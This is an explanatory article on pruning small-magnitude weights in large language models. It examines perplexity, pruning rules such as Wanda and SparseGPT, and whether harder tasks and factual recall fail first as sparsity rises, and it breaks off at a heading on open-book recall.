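# Small-magnitude weights, stored knowledge and hard-task ability in language models

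## Weight size, pruning and perplexity

Pruning removes parameters from a trained neural network, usually to make it smaller or faster. The simplest method sets the smallest weights to zero, on the assumption that weights near zero have little effect. In a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, this can leave average next-word prediction nearly unchanged, though how much can be removed varies greatly between models. Some researchers have found that the same pruning harms difficult tasks and factual recall more than the average suggests. Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023) argued in *Junk DNA Hypothesis* that small weights hold knowledge that hard tasks need. Judging that claim requires knowing what a single weight contributes and what researchers measure when they report that removing it did no harm.

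### What one weight contributes

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. In between, it represents each token as a list of numbers and transforms that list many times over by multiplying it with weight matrices, which are rectangular tables of learned numbers. If the incoming list is $x$ and the matrix is $W$, the $i$-th number of the outgoing list is

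$$y_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\, x_j$$

Each weight $W_{ij}$ therefore connects one input to one output and adds one term to one sum. In LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta used in much of the pruning literature, most of these sums have 4,096 terms. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that matrices of this kind hold around 99% of a model's parameters. Pruning studies usually don't prune the rest.

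The magnitude of a weight is its absolute value, $|w|$. If all the inputs are about equally large, a weight of 0.001 contributes a thousandth as much as a weight of 1, and setting it to zero barely changes the output. But pruning removes many small weights at once, so their combined effect matters. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have mean zero and the same variance, the expected squared error in the output, as a fraction of the expected squared output, equals the removed weights' share of the sum of squared weights, $\sum w^2$.

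For weights that follow a normal distribution centred on zero, that share has a simple formula. If pruning removes every weight within $t$ standard deviations of zero, the removed weights carry

$$s(t) = \big[2\Phi(t) - 1\big] - 2t\,\varphi(t)$$

of the total squared size, where $\varphi$ is the normal density, $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution, and the bracket is the fraction of weights removed. The smallest 10% of weights lie within 0.126 standard deviations and carry about 0.05% of the total. The smallest 30% carry about 1.5%, and the smallest 50% about 7%. A random half would carry half.

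These figures make the method look slightly better than it is, because they are squares. Taking square roots gives a typical output error of about 2% of the output's typical size when the smallest tenth of the weights is removed, 12% at three tenths and 27% at one half.

Measurements on a real layer are close to the formula's predictions. Su and Wang (2026), in *ROSE*, pruned one attention matrix of Llama-2-7B by magnitude and found relative output errors of 0.15, 0.22, 0.32 and 0.50 after removing 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the weights. The formula gives 0.13, 0.22, 0.35 and 0.56. This comparison assumes that their relative error is a ratio of squares, like the squared error their method minimises. It also covers only one matrix, and the assumption of equally large inputs fails badly elsewhere.

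Sun and colleagues give the example of a neuron with two inputs, $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where $w_1$ is the smaller weight. Magnitude pruning always removes $w_1$. But in language models above roughly six billion parameters, a few input positions carry values about 100 times larger than the rest. If $w_1 = 0.05$ has an input of 100 and $w_2 = 1$ has an input of 1, the small weight contributes 5 to the sum and the large one contributes 1, so removing $w_1$ is much worse than removing $w_2$.

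### Rules for choosing what to remove

Sparsity is the share of weights that pruning has set to zero, and the dense model is the original with none removed. Magnitude pruning scores each weight by its absolute value,

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|$$

and zeroes the lowest scorers until it reaches a chosen sparsity. It is "one-shot" when this happens once, with no retraining afterwards. Yin and colleagues chose the one-shot version because the small weights are then the only difference between the two models they compare, which makes it the cleanest test of what small weights do.

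Sun and colleagues' own method, Wanda, corrects for the size of the inputs:

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

Here $\lVert X_j \rVert_2$ is the square root of the summed squares of input $j$ over a sample of text called the calibration data, often 128 passages of ordinary web text. Wanda also ranks each weight only against others that feed the same output, so every output loses the same fraction of its connections.

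A description of "the smallest weights" is incomplete unless it states which weights were ranked together, because that choice can greatly change the damage from pruning. Sun and colleagues removed half of LLaMA-7B's weights by magnitude and measured perplexity, an error measure defined below, where lower is better. The dense model scores 5.68. The pruned model scored 17.29 when weights were ranked across a whole layer, 13.41 when they were ranked among weights that share an output, and 8.86 when they were ranked among weights that share an input. In the last case, every weight in a group multiplies the same number, so magnitude and the Wanda score produce the same ranking. In this model at least, much of the harm from magnitude pruning comes from comparing weights on small inputs with weights on large ones.

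Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, took a different route and let the surviving weights change. For each layer they look for a mask $M$, a table of ones and zeros in which a zero marks a removed weight, and for new values $\widehat{W}$ of the remaining weights, such that the layer's output on calibration text moves as little as possible:

$$\min_{M,\,\widehat{W}} \; \lVert W X - (M \odot \widehat{W}) X \rVert_2^2$$

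$X$ holds the layer's inputs, $\odot$ multiplies two tables entry by entry, and the double bars denote the sum of squared differences. The mask must meet the target sparsity. Solving this exactly is infeasible for large layers, so SparseGPT works through the matrix column by column. After zeroing a weight, it adjusts weights further along the same row to compensate for the error, using second-order information (how steeply the error rises as weights change together). This adjustment makes SparseGPT good for compression but poor for studying what the removed weights contributed, because the remaining weights change too.

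All three rules can be used with different constraints on where the zeros go. Unstructured sparsity allows them anywhere. N:M sparsity keeps exactly N weights in every group of M consecutive ones. The 2:4 pattern is popular because Nvidia's chips can exploit it, and Sun and colleagues measured matrix multiplications running about 1.6 times faster. But the constraint can raise perplexity, since a group of four important weights must still lose two. Under magnitude pruning, moving from unstructured 50% sparsity to 2:4 raised LLaMA-7B's perplexity from 17.29 to 42.13. Larger groups reduce this effect. In *From 2:4 to 8:16 sparsity patterns in LLMs for Outliers and Weights* (2025), pruning LLaMA-3-8B with a more refined scoring rule multiplied its perplexity by 3.07 at 2:4 and by only 1.69 at 8:16, though both patterns remove half the weights.

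Structured pruning removes whole neurons, attention heads (the parallel units that bring in information from earlier tokens) or layers. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) compares methods that thin each layer with methods that drop whole blocks or parts of blocks. Structured pruning is less precise than removing individual weights. When Sun and colleagues removed the 10% of LLaMA-7B's neurons with the weakest output, perplexity rose to 16.43, about as high as after removing half of all individual weights by magnitude. Removing a neuron also removes its large weights, so structured pruning can reveal little about small weights in particular.

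### Perplexity, and how much it rises

Perplexity is the usual yardstick in this field. For a text of $T$ tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always spread its probability evenly over $k$ tokens, the right one among them, would score $k$. So dense LLaMA-7B, at 5.68 on a set of Wikipedia articles known as WikiText, is on average about as uncertain as someone choosing among five or six equally likely continuations. Absolute values shift with the test setup: dense Llama-2-7B scores 5.12 in Sun and colleagues' tests and 5.47 in *AutoAssumption* (2026). Only comparisons within one setup mean much.

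The table shows some of Sun and colleagues' results on WikiText. OPT, from Meta, and Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, are older families of open models.

| Model | Sparsity | Dense | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 50% | 5.68 | 17.29 | 7.26 | 7.22 |
| LLaMA-65B | 50% | 3.56 | 5.90 | 4.57 | 4.57 |
| Llama-2-70B | 50% | 3.12 | 4.98 | 3.98 | 3.98 |
| OPT-13B | 20% | 10.13 | about 9,000 | 10.07 | 10.10 |
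| Pythia-12B | 10% | 8.59 | 127.76 | 8.59 | 8.59 |

The Pythia row is hard to reconcile with the idea that small weights are negligible. The smallest tenth of the weights carries a two-thousandth of the total squared size by the normal-distribution calculation, yet removing it multiplied perplexity by fifteen. Wanda removed just as many weights without measurably raising perplexity. Sun and colleagues attribute the failure of magnitude pruning to the fact that it ignores input size. The contrast with Wanda is consistent with that explanation, although they did not trace Pythia's rise in perplexity to particular weights.

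LLaMA models tolerate magnitude pruning better, but their perplexity rises sharply beyond a certain sparsity. In *The Sparsity Whisperer* (2026), magnitude pruning takes Llama-2-7B to a perplexity of 14.9 at 50% sparsity, 59 at 55% and about 3,700 at 60%, while Llama-2-70B is still at 8.2 at 60%. Lower sparsities do less damage. *Effective Model Pruning* (2025) uses an adaptive rule to pick the sparsity for each model, and magnitude pruning at about 37% on average keeps the LLaMA models within roughly one point of perplexity and one percentage point of accuracy of their dense versions.

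The common claim that the smallest weights barely matter to next-word prediction holds for some models at moderate sparsity but fails for others even at low sparsity. The broader claim that many weights can be removed if the selection takes their inputs into account holds up well. *AutoAssumption* reran eleven published alternatives to magnitude pruning on LLaMA-7B at 50% sparsity, and all of them gave perplexities between 6.89 and 7.49, compared with 17.26 for magnitude pruning.

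### How small weights came to look dispensable

The belief that small weights can be removed with little harm is older than large language models. In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, Han and colleagues (2015) trained image classifiers, removed every connection whose weight fell below a threshold, and retrained what was left, repeating the cycle where it helped. This reduced AlexNet from 61 million parameters to 6.7 million with no loss of accuracy, and the larger VGG-16 from 138 million to 10.3 million. Much of the reduction depended on retraining, which let the remaining connections compensate for the missing ones. But even without retraining, they could remove half of AlexNet's connections with no loss of accuracy, which they called a "free lunch".

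Jaiswal, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Essential Sparsity in Large Pre-trained Models*, carried the idea over to transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. They define essential sparsity as a turning point. Write $\theta$ for the dense model's weights, $m$ for the pruning mask, and $\mathcal{E}$ for the model's score on some task. The pruned model must satisfy

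$$\mathcal{E}(m \odot \theta) \;\ge\; \mathcal{E}(\theta) - \epsilon$$

with $\epsilon$ set at 1%, while removing a small further portion of weights pushes the score below that line. The sparsity at which this happens is the essential sparsity of that model on that task. Across BERT (an early language model from Google), three small OPT models and two image transformers, they reported that about 30–50% of the weights could go in one shot, chosen by magnitude alone, without a significant drop. For OPT-1.3B, 40% came to more than 500 million parameters.

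This seems to contradict the table above. Removing a fifth of OPT-13B's weights ruins its next-word prediction, and Frantar and Alistarh measured a perplexity of about 17,000 for OPT-1.3B itself at 50% sparsity. The most likely reason for the gap is that Jaiswal and colleagues fine-tuned the surviving weights on each language task, for three to five passes through its training data, before testing. Their pruning is "without retraining" only in the sense that they needed no training to choose which weights to remove. A network that predicts the next word badly after pruning may still be a good starting point for learning to classify sentences.

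Their one test without any fine-tuning used Vicuna-7B, a chat model built on LLaMA, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering more than 50 subjects. Again, they could remove a large fraction of the weights before scores fell significantly. But LLaMA models tolerate pruning better than OPT models, so the result does not carry over to OPT. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, restate the finding without these details, saying that 30–50% of weights can be removed without retraining.

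### Dispensable for what?

How much pruning appears to harm a model can depend on the test. Wanda at 50% sparsity raised Llama-2-7B's perplexity from 5.12 to 6.42 in Sun and colleagues' experiments, and lowered its average on seven fairly easy language tasks from 59.7% to 56.2%. On MMLU, the same model fell from 52.1% to 39.3%. Guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so the model lost nearly half of its margin over chance.

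Perplexity is an average over tokens, so it can hide a loss like that. Most tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict, and few depend on any particular skill or fact. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) reports a starker split in models compressed for financial work. After pruning with Wanda, a model kept much of its ability to classify texts but lost most of its ability to answer numerical questions, a difference that a single perplexity figure cannot show.

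Perplexity can improve even when a model gets much worse at a task. *Half the Experts, All the Code* (2026) removed a random half of the "experts" from a Qwen model, which are interchangeable sub-networks among which the model routes its tokens. Perplexity on code improved from 5.38 to 4.82, but the share of programming problems the model solved on its first attempt fell by 57.9 percentage points. The paper's explanation is that perplexity scores each token given the correct text before it, so mistakes never accumulate, whereas a model writing a program has to continue from its own errors. Experts are much larger units than single weights, so this result does not show whether removing small weights has the same effect.

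Jaiswal and colleagues had already seen that the turning point varies by task, and suggested that it might depend on the task's complexity. On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, BERT could lose about 60% of its weights before its score dropped sharply, while OPT-1.3B, with roughly ten times as many parameters, could lose no more than 40%. If complexity does determine how many small weights a model can spare, pruning should hurt performance on harder tasks sooner, which can be tested once "harder" is defined.

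## Task difficulty and the order in which tasks fail

Yin and colleagues first posted their hypothesis in 2023 and published a revised version in 2024 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They called it the junk DNA hypothesis, after the parts of the genome that do not code for proteins, which biologists long thought were useless. In the 2024 version, they claim that small weights encode knowledge a model needs for difficult tasks, so hard tasks start to fail before easy ones as magnitude pruning removes more of these weights. They also claim that further training cannot repair the loss. They tested this second claim in separate retraining experiments.

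Essential sparsity, the turning point that Jaiswal and colleagues defined, gives the first claim a precise form. Let $s^*(t)$ be a model's essential sparsity on task $t$, and $D(t)$ the difficulty of that task. The prediction is

$$D(t_1) < D(t_2) \;\Rightarrow\; s^*(t_1) \ge s^*(t_2)$$

If hard tasks do fail first, as predicted, that doesn't establish the reason Yin and colleagues give for it. Hard tasks may simply leave less room for error, in which case almost any damage to the model would affect them first.

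Earlier papers had already linked the effects of pruning to difficulty. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) found that image classifiers pruned to 50% sparsity kept almost all of their overall accuracy (75.9%, against 76.7% for unpruned classifiers) but changed their answers on a small set of images that unpruned classifiers also tended to get wrong. In *Sparsity May Cry*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) pruned models for commonsense questions, arithmetic, translation and protein prediction. They reported larger losses on the harder datasets, and some models were already worse at 5% sparsity.

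### Six ways to make a task harder

Difficulty has no agreed unit, so Yin and colleagues varied it in six ways. The last column of the table gives the expected score from guessing.

| What varies | From easy to hard | Data | Model | Guessing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data | Full training set down to a small sample | GLUE | RoBERTa-Base | Same at every level |
| Answer options | 2, 3, 4 | MMLU | Vicuna-7B | 50%, 33%, 25% |
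| Context length | Short passage, longer passages, no passage | TriviaQA | Vicuna-7B | About 0 |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 5, 3, 1, 0 | MMLU | Vicuna-7B | 25% at every level |
| Human–model gap | PIQA, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA | The same three | Vicuna-13B | 50%, 25%, 25% |
| Question type | Multiple choice, factoid | MMLU, FreebaseQA | Vicuna-7B | 25%, about 0 |

Only the first setting involves fine-tuning. Yin and colleagues pruned RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, by magnitude. They then fine-tuned what remained on varying amounts of data from GLUE, a collection of short language-understanding tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive, and compared it with a dense copy fine-tuned on the same data. In their view, less data makes a task harder to learn, even though the task itself stays the same.

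The context-length setting used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with documents containing the answers. The open-book versions kept a chosen percentage of the text around each answer, so the answer was always present but the model had to find it in more or less text. The hardest version was closed-book, with no text.

The human–model gap is the only one of the six that puts a number on difficulty:

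$$D = \frac{\text{human score} - \text{dense model score}}{\text{human score}}$$

PIQA covers everyday physical problems, HellaSwag requires choosing the most likely continuation of a scene, and OpenBookQA covers elementary science. People score 95.0% on PIQA, 95.6% on HellaSwag and 92.0% on OpenBookQA, while Vicuna-13B scores 78.35%, 59.68% and 36.40%. The difficulty scores are therefore 17.5% for PIQA, 37.6% for HellaSwag and 60.4% for OpenBookQA.

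In the last setting, the model has to pick a letter for MMLU and produce the name of a person, place or thing for FreebaseQA. Yin and colleagues class FreebaseQA as harder because the model has to retrieve the fact and write out the answer. They repeated every setting except the first with Wanda and SparseGPT and reported the same order, though both methods helped easy tasks more than hard ones. Quantization did not produce a smooth order in their tests.

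### How they measured the damage

Dense scores vary from task to task, so Yin and colleagues express each loss as a share of the dense score. If $f_d$ is the dense score on a task and $f_p$ the pruned score, the normalised drop is

$$\frac{f_p - f_d}{f_d}$$

A fall from 50% to 45% is a normalised drop of 10% (leaving out the minus sign, as the rest of this section does).

They then measure how fast the drop grows with sparsity, using the Theil–Sen slope. This takes every pair of points on a curve, computes the slope of the line through each pair, and keeps the median:

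$$m = \operatorname{median}_{i<j} \; \frac{y_j - y_i}{x_j - x_i}$$

Suppose a task loses 0%, 1%, 4% and 12% of its dense score at sparsities of 0%, 10%, 20% and 30%. The six pairs of measurements give slopes of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.55 and 0.8. The median is 0.35, so the task loses about 0.35% of its dense score for each percentage point of sparsity. The method is useful because one odd measurement barely changes the median. Yin and colleagues report steeper slopes for harder tasks.

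But a slope summarises the whole curve, including sparsities at which the model has stopped working, so a steep slope doesn't show the early damage that the hypothesis predicts. The paper also reports Spearman rank correlations, which measure how consistently one quantity rises with another. They lie between 0.975 and 1 for pruning in the option-count and context-length settings. Each one relates damage to sparsity at a single level of difficulty, so it shows that more pruning does more harm, but not whether harder versions of a task degrade at lower sparsity.

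The thresholds are more direct evidence about the prediction. On easy versions of the tasks, models could lose about 10–15% of their weights without performing significantly worse. Vicuna-7B could lose 14% of its weights and still match its dense score on MMLU with five worked examples in the prompt, but not with none.

In their 2023 version, Yin and colleagues reported a much wider gap between easy and hard tasks. RoBERTa fine-tuned on most of its data, and Vicuna-7B with documents to consult, could lose 30–50% of their weights before performing worse. With only a tenth or a quarter of the data, RoBERTa could lose 20% at most. Closed-book answers got worse at 5–10%, and translation involving Gujarati and Burmese by the multilingual model mBART got worse at 5%. The 2024 version leaves out the translation test and puts the threshold for easy tasks far lower, so its evidence for a large difference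 between easy and hard tasks is weaker.

### What guessing does to the numbers

Changing the number of answer options also changes the score a model would get by guessing, which the normalised drop does not account for. Suppose pruning lowers a model's score from 46% to 38% on four-option questions, and from 70% to 62% on two-option versions of the same questions. Both scores fall by eight points, but the normalised drops are 17% and 11%, so the four-option task looks more fragile.

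A model that knew nothing would still score 25% on the first task and 50% on the second. Only the part above that can reflect knowledge. Writing $c$ for the guessing score, the corrected drop is

$$\frac{f_p - f_d}{f_d - c}$$

With four options, the model's margin over chance fell from 21 points to 13, a loss of 38%. With two options, it fell from 20 to 12, a loss of 40%. The difference has disappeared and even reversed slightly.

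The problem gets worse if we assume that the model either knows an answer or guesses. Suppose it knows 30% of the answers before pruning and 20% afterwards, whatever the number of options. Its score then falls from 65% to 60% with two options, from 53.3% to 46.7% with three, and from 47.5% to 40% with four. The normalised drops are 7.7%, 12.5% and 15.8%, while the drop corrected for guessing is one third in each case. The normalised drops rise with the number of options, as they would if the hypothesis were true, even though pruning removed the same knowledge in all three cases.

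Published results contain pairs like this. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) reports task scores for Llama-2-7B after SparseGPT removed 70% of its weights. The score fell from 69.8% to 58.1% on WinoGrande, which offers two options per question, and from 75.6% to 44.6% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions that mostly offer four. The normalised drops, measured as a share of the original score, are 17% and 41%, which makes ARC-Easy look much more fragile. The corrected drops, measured as a share of the original score above chance, are 59% and 61%. SparseGPT is a poor way to test the role of small weights, but these figures show how much of an apparent difference between tasks can come from the measure.

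The option-count setting therefore gives little support to the hypothesis as it stands. The normalised drop would produce the reported pattern even if having more wrong answers to reject did not make a question harder for a damaged model, although it may well do so. Yin and colleagues plot these results but do not tabulate the scores needed to correct for this.

A badly damaged model can score well below one divided by the number of options. In the same Llama-2-7B results, magnitude pruning to 70% sparsity leaves HellaSwag at 25.9% and WinoGrande at 49.2%, close to the 25% and 50% expected from guessing. OpenBookQA, which has four options like HellaSwag, falls to 15.4%. A common way of scoring such tests is to take the answer text that the model rates as most probable, and a badly damaged model may systematically give higher probability to the wrong kind of text. A correction for guessing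 should use the score to which a badly damaged model falls, where someone has measured it.

### Comparing different tasks

Measuring difficulty by the human–model gap has the guessing problem and a second problem. A low dense score makes a task count as difficult, and the normalised drop is calculated by dividing by that same score. Losing one percentage point is therefore a drop of 1.3% on PIQA, 1.7% on HellaSwag and 2.7% on OpenBookQA. Even if pruning took the same number of points from all three, the results would come out in the predicted order.

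The three tasks would also come out in that order if Vicuna-13B lost all its ability on them at once. Falling to chance on PIQA is a normalised drop of only 36%, because guessing gets half the answers right. The equivalent drop is about 58% on HellaSwag. On OpenBookQA it would be between 58% and 66%, assuming that Vicuna-13B ends up at the 12–15% that Llama-2-7B reaches under magnitude pruning and Wanda. The order is therefore poor evidence about which task fails first, unless the drops still differ after correcting for chance. Small early declines are also hard to measure. OpenBookQA has 500 test questions, so a score of 36% has a standard error of about two points, or 6% of the score.

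Yin and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in this measure. If people and models both do badly on a task, the gap between them is small and the task counts as easy. The measure also depends on the model, so the same task can go from hard to easy when a better model appears. RoBERTa-Large beats the human score on QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, so QQP gets a difficulty of −14.2%.

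Some of their other pairings compare tasks scored in different ways. They rate CoLA (judging grammar) as harder than SST-2 (judging sentiment), and STS-B (rating the similarity of two sentences) as harder than QQP. By convention, researchers score CoLA and STS-B with correlation measures, on which a guessing model gets about zero, and SST-2 and QQP with accuracy, on which it gets about half or more. In both pairs, the score on the task rated harder can therefore drop further before it reaches the level of guessing. The gap between CoLA and SST-2 is also tiny, at 2.3% against 1.6%. Yin and colleagues noted in 2023 that the metrics in these pairs did not match well.

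The forerunner study by Liu and colleagues fares better, because the difference it found between tasks remains after correcting for chance. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on CSQA, a set of commonsense questions with five options, and on WinoGrande. At 59% sparsity, every pruned model they tried was at chance on CSQA. Accuracy fell from 77.3% to 20%, which they describe as a loss of up to 74%, and no model could have lost much more. On WinoGrande, the two best pruning methods lost only about 3–10% at the same sparsity. Even if that means ten full percentage points, it is less than two fifths of the margin over chance, while on CSQA the models lost the whole margin.

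The difference between CSQA and WinoGrande may not be due to difficulty, though. CSQA has about 12,000 questions and WinoGrande 44,000, and Liu and colleagues trained for 3,000 steps on CSQA and nearly 24,000 on WinoGrande, so the weights left after pruning had far more training in which to adapt to WinoGrande. Liu and colleagues' arithmetic results avoid the guessing problem because the model has to write an equation. On those tasks, the models again lost more on the two harder datasets than on the easiest one.

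Guessing also distorts the comparison between factoid and multiple-choice questions. A model can lose 100% of its score on FreebaseQA, but if its dense MMLU score is 46%, as in the invented example, it can lose only about 46% of that score before it reaches chance. This must explain some of the reported gap, but probably not all of it. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, removed eight of the feed-forward layers (which process each token separately) from Mistral-7B-Instruct. Its MMLU score fell from 62.1% to 59.1%, a drop of 8% after correcting for guessing. Its score on NQ-Open, a set of factual questions that the model answers in its own words, fell from 27.9% to 2.0%, a drop of 93%.

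The same model without the eight layers scored zero on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and on a programming test. He and colleagues also found the split between choosing and writing when they pruned individual weights with Wanda. They attribute the split to the form of the answer. On a multiple-choice question, the model compares the probabilities of a few options once. To write an answer, it has to pick each token from its entire vocabulary, and its errors accumulate. They find that pruning changes a model's internal representations only slightly, but that the last step, which converts raw scores into probabilities, magnifies the change. A model could therefore fail factoid questions because it had lost the fact or because it could no longer write the answer reliably, and we can't tell which from the comparison between FreebaseQA and MMLU.

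### Comparing versions of the same task

The other three settings keep the guessing score fixed, and their results are more robust to correcting for chance. The corrected drop equals the normalised drop multiplied by $f_d/(f_d - c)$. For a fixed $c$ above zero, this factor grows as the dense score falls. So if the harder version has the lower dense score, as one would expect, the correction widens the gap. For TriviaQA, where guessing almost never works, the correction changes almost nothing.

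In these settings, it is hard to tell what made the task harder. For example, a model given five worked examples can see that the expected answer is a single letter, while a model given none has to rely on the instruction. A pruned model might fail without examples because it no longer keeps to the format, even if it knows as much about law or chemistry as before. Yin and colleagues chose the number of examples as their difficulty scale because the dense model did better with more of them, but the questions are equally hard throughout, so the scale measures how much help the prompt gives.

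Limiting the fine-tuning data raises a different issue. The dense and pruned models learn from the same sample, but the pruned model also has to recover from the damage done by pruning, and more data helps it do so. The results could therefore mean that a task with little data needs the small weights, or that a damaged model needs more data to recover. The translation results of Liu and colleagues have the same ambiguity. They fine-tuned mBART on two, five or ten languages and tested every version on all ten. With the better pruning methods, performance began to fall behind the dense model at 20% sparsity when fine-tuning used two languages, 49% when it used five and 59% when it used ten. The test was the same each time, but the number of tested languages included in fine-tuning changed.

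In their 2023 translation experiment, Yin and colleagues tested some models without fine-tuning them on the languages in question. Recovery through fine-tuning therefore can't explain those results, and neither can guessing, because a random string of words scores almost zero as a translation. Removing 5% of the weights made translation worse in languages for which mBART had seen little text. This is among the better pieces of evidence that rarely used knowledge is lost early, but it comes from one model and a few language pairs, and they found a larger decline after fine-tuning than before it.

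Varying the context length tests two abilities, searching text and recalling facts, though it seems to form a single scale. A model has more text to search in a full document than in a short passage, but with no document it must answer from memory. Vicuna-7B could get worse at both for unrelated reasons. Only the change from a full document to no document bears on whether small weights store facts, and it compares reading with recall more than an easy task with a hard one.

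### Less margin for error

An order that survives all these checks could still arise without small weights having any special role. In another invented case, pruning lowers the log-odds of a correct answer, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, by 1 on every question. If the dense model answers an easy question correctly 98% of the time and a harder one 60% of the time, the pruned model's rates are 95% and 36%. The normalised drops are 3% and 41%. Harder questions fail first even though the damage was uniform, because the dense model's log-odds on them were lower to begin with.

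Hooker and colleagues trained 30 dense and 30 pruned image classifiers for each condition and selected the images on which the two groups' most common answers differed. Dense classifiers got only 39.8% of these images right, against 76.8% overall. But when dense classifiers are already split on an image, a small change can alter their most common answer, so this selection method favours hard images. Human reviewers also judged that 20% of the selected images had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others, and a pruned classifier that changes its answer on a mislabelled image has not necessarily forgotten anything.

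To separate the two explanations, researchers need to compare removing small weights with other kinds of damage of the same size. If removing random weights or adding noise makes tasks fail in the same order, then the order reflects the tasks rather than the small weights.

### Tests on newer models

RoBERTa dates from 2019 and Vicuna from 2023. Vicuna's score on OpenBookQA leaves little room to observe a decline. Tolerance to pruning also differs greatly between model families, such as LLaMA and OPT, so the 10–15% figure is not a reliable guide to current models. No one appears to have published a repeat of the six settings on models from 2025 or 2026.

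The closest study is Song and Zheng (2026), *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*, which used structured pruning to narrow the feed-forward layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. At the first attempt, the unpruned model solves 91.5% of the programming problems in HumanEval+, with answers averaging 270 tokens, and 54.8% of those in the harder LiveCodeBench, with answers averaging 3,489. Song and Zheng allowed 512 attempts at each problem and counted the problems solved at least once. With 10% of the width removed, the model reached about 98–99% of the unpruned model's count on both sets. With 30% removed, it reached 97.5% of that count on HumanEval+ and 67.6% on LiveCodeBench. The corresponding figures for GLM-4.7-Flash were 94.4% and 59.2%. Guessing almost never produces a program that passes its tests, so chance does not explain the larger drop on the harder set.

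Song and Zheng also looked at the 28 LiveCodeBench problems that the dense model had answered correctly in every sample. They divided these into the 14 with shorter answers and the 14 with longer ones. After 30% narrowing, the model was right 65.0% of the time on the first group and 29.9% on the second, so the dense score alone doesn't fully measure how vulnerable a problem is. The narrowed model also did worse on HumanEval+ problems with longer answers, but the pattern was less stable for mathematics, and Song and Zheng warn that length may be a proxy for other demands.

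Their results also don't fit the idea that pruning cuts the chance of success on every problem by the same factor. If it did, a version of the Qwen model with 40% of its width removed should have solved 92.1% of the problems from AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, at least once, but it solved 63.3%. Pruning could still reduce the log-odds of success equally on every problem, which would also affect harder problems more.

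Tasks do not always fail in this order. When Song and Zheng removed experts instead of narrowing layers, the Qwen model showed some exceptions to the pattern on code. On Minerva, a set of 272 mathematics problems, removing 80% of the experts raised the number that the model solved at least once from 226 to 235. It no longer solved 14 problems but solved 23 new ones, though differences in grading complicate the comparison. Such gains do not fit a simple scale on which pruning removes the hardest problems first.

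Reasoning models, which write out long chains of working, mostly show the expected order, with harder tasks losing more accuracy. *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long–Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026) reports that pruning lowered one such model's score by 1.9 points on GSM8K, 3.1 on the harder MATH-500 and 14.0 on AIME. But which of two hard tasks suffers more can change as sparsity rises. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) tracks how many of a dense model's correct answers remain correct after pruning. At 10% sparsity, the pruned model kept 72% of them on AIME and 81% on LiveCodeBench. At 50%, it kept 56% and 38%. The AIME figures rest on only about 27 answers per run, so the difference at 10% sparsity may be noise.

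Next-word prediction doesn't always outlast other abilities. In *Beyond Single-Dimensional Compression* (2026), it deteriorated faster than multiple-choice comprehension. The paper's explanation is that a model can still answer multiple-choice questions correctly despite some noise, whereas next-word prediction has to be precise. Perplexity has no upper limit, while multiple-choice accuracy stops falling at chance, so a comparison between the two depends heavily on how they are scaled.

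Failures can follow an order even within one task. In *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, Zhang and Lange (2026) pruned and then fine-tuned four models that turn spoken-style requests into commands for household devices. The models lost the specifics of a request, such as the right device or setting, before they lost the general kind of action. The study removed layers, width or experts rather than small weights, but its result suggests defining difficulty by how exact an answer must be to count as correct, which is a narrower measure than a benchmark average.

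## Recall of facts stored in the weights

Factual questions require exact answers, so a model that can still identify a novel as a wartime thriller but can no longer name its author gets no credit when asked who wrote it. Facts are also the clearest example of the knowledge that Yin and colleagues say small weights hold. Researchers test recall by comparing a model's performance on closed-book questions, which it must answer from its weights alone, with its performance on open-book ones.

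### How an average hides lost facts

Because perplexity averages over tokens, heavy damage to a few of them can disappear in it. Suppose that a share $f$ of the tokens in a text depends on recalled facts, and that pruning raises the loss on those tokens by $\Delta$ while leaving the rest unchanged. Then

$$\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{pruned}} = \mathrm{PPL}_{\text{dense}} \cdot e^{f\Delta}$$

If one token in 200 depends on a fact and the loss on those tokens rises by 2 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural), the average loss rises by 0.01 nats and a perplexity of 8.00 becomes 8.08. But a rise of 2 nats divides the probability of the right token by about 7.4. A model that gave the right name a probability of 60% would now give it 8%, and would probably output a different one.

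Pruning LLaMA-7B to 50% sparsity with Wanda raised its perplexity from 5.68 to 7.26 in Sun and colleagues' tests, an average loss increase of 0.245 nats per token. If forgotten facts on one token in 200 explained the whole increase, the loss on each of those tokens would have risen by 49 nats, which is implausible. Most of the increase must therefore come from other tokens. Neither a flat nor a rising perplexity shows whether a model has kept its facts.

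Pruning methods that rely on calibration data have a similar weakness. Wanda and SparseGPT score weights by their total effect across a sample of web text. A weight that mattered only when the text mentioned one obscure novelist would add almost nothing to that total. It would also barely affect the curvature of the average loss, so its score could be too low under a curvature-based method as well.

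### Answering from memory and from documents

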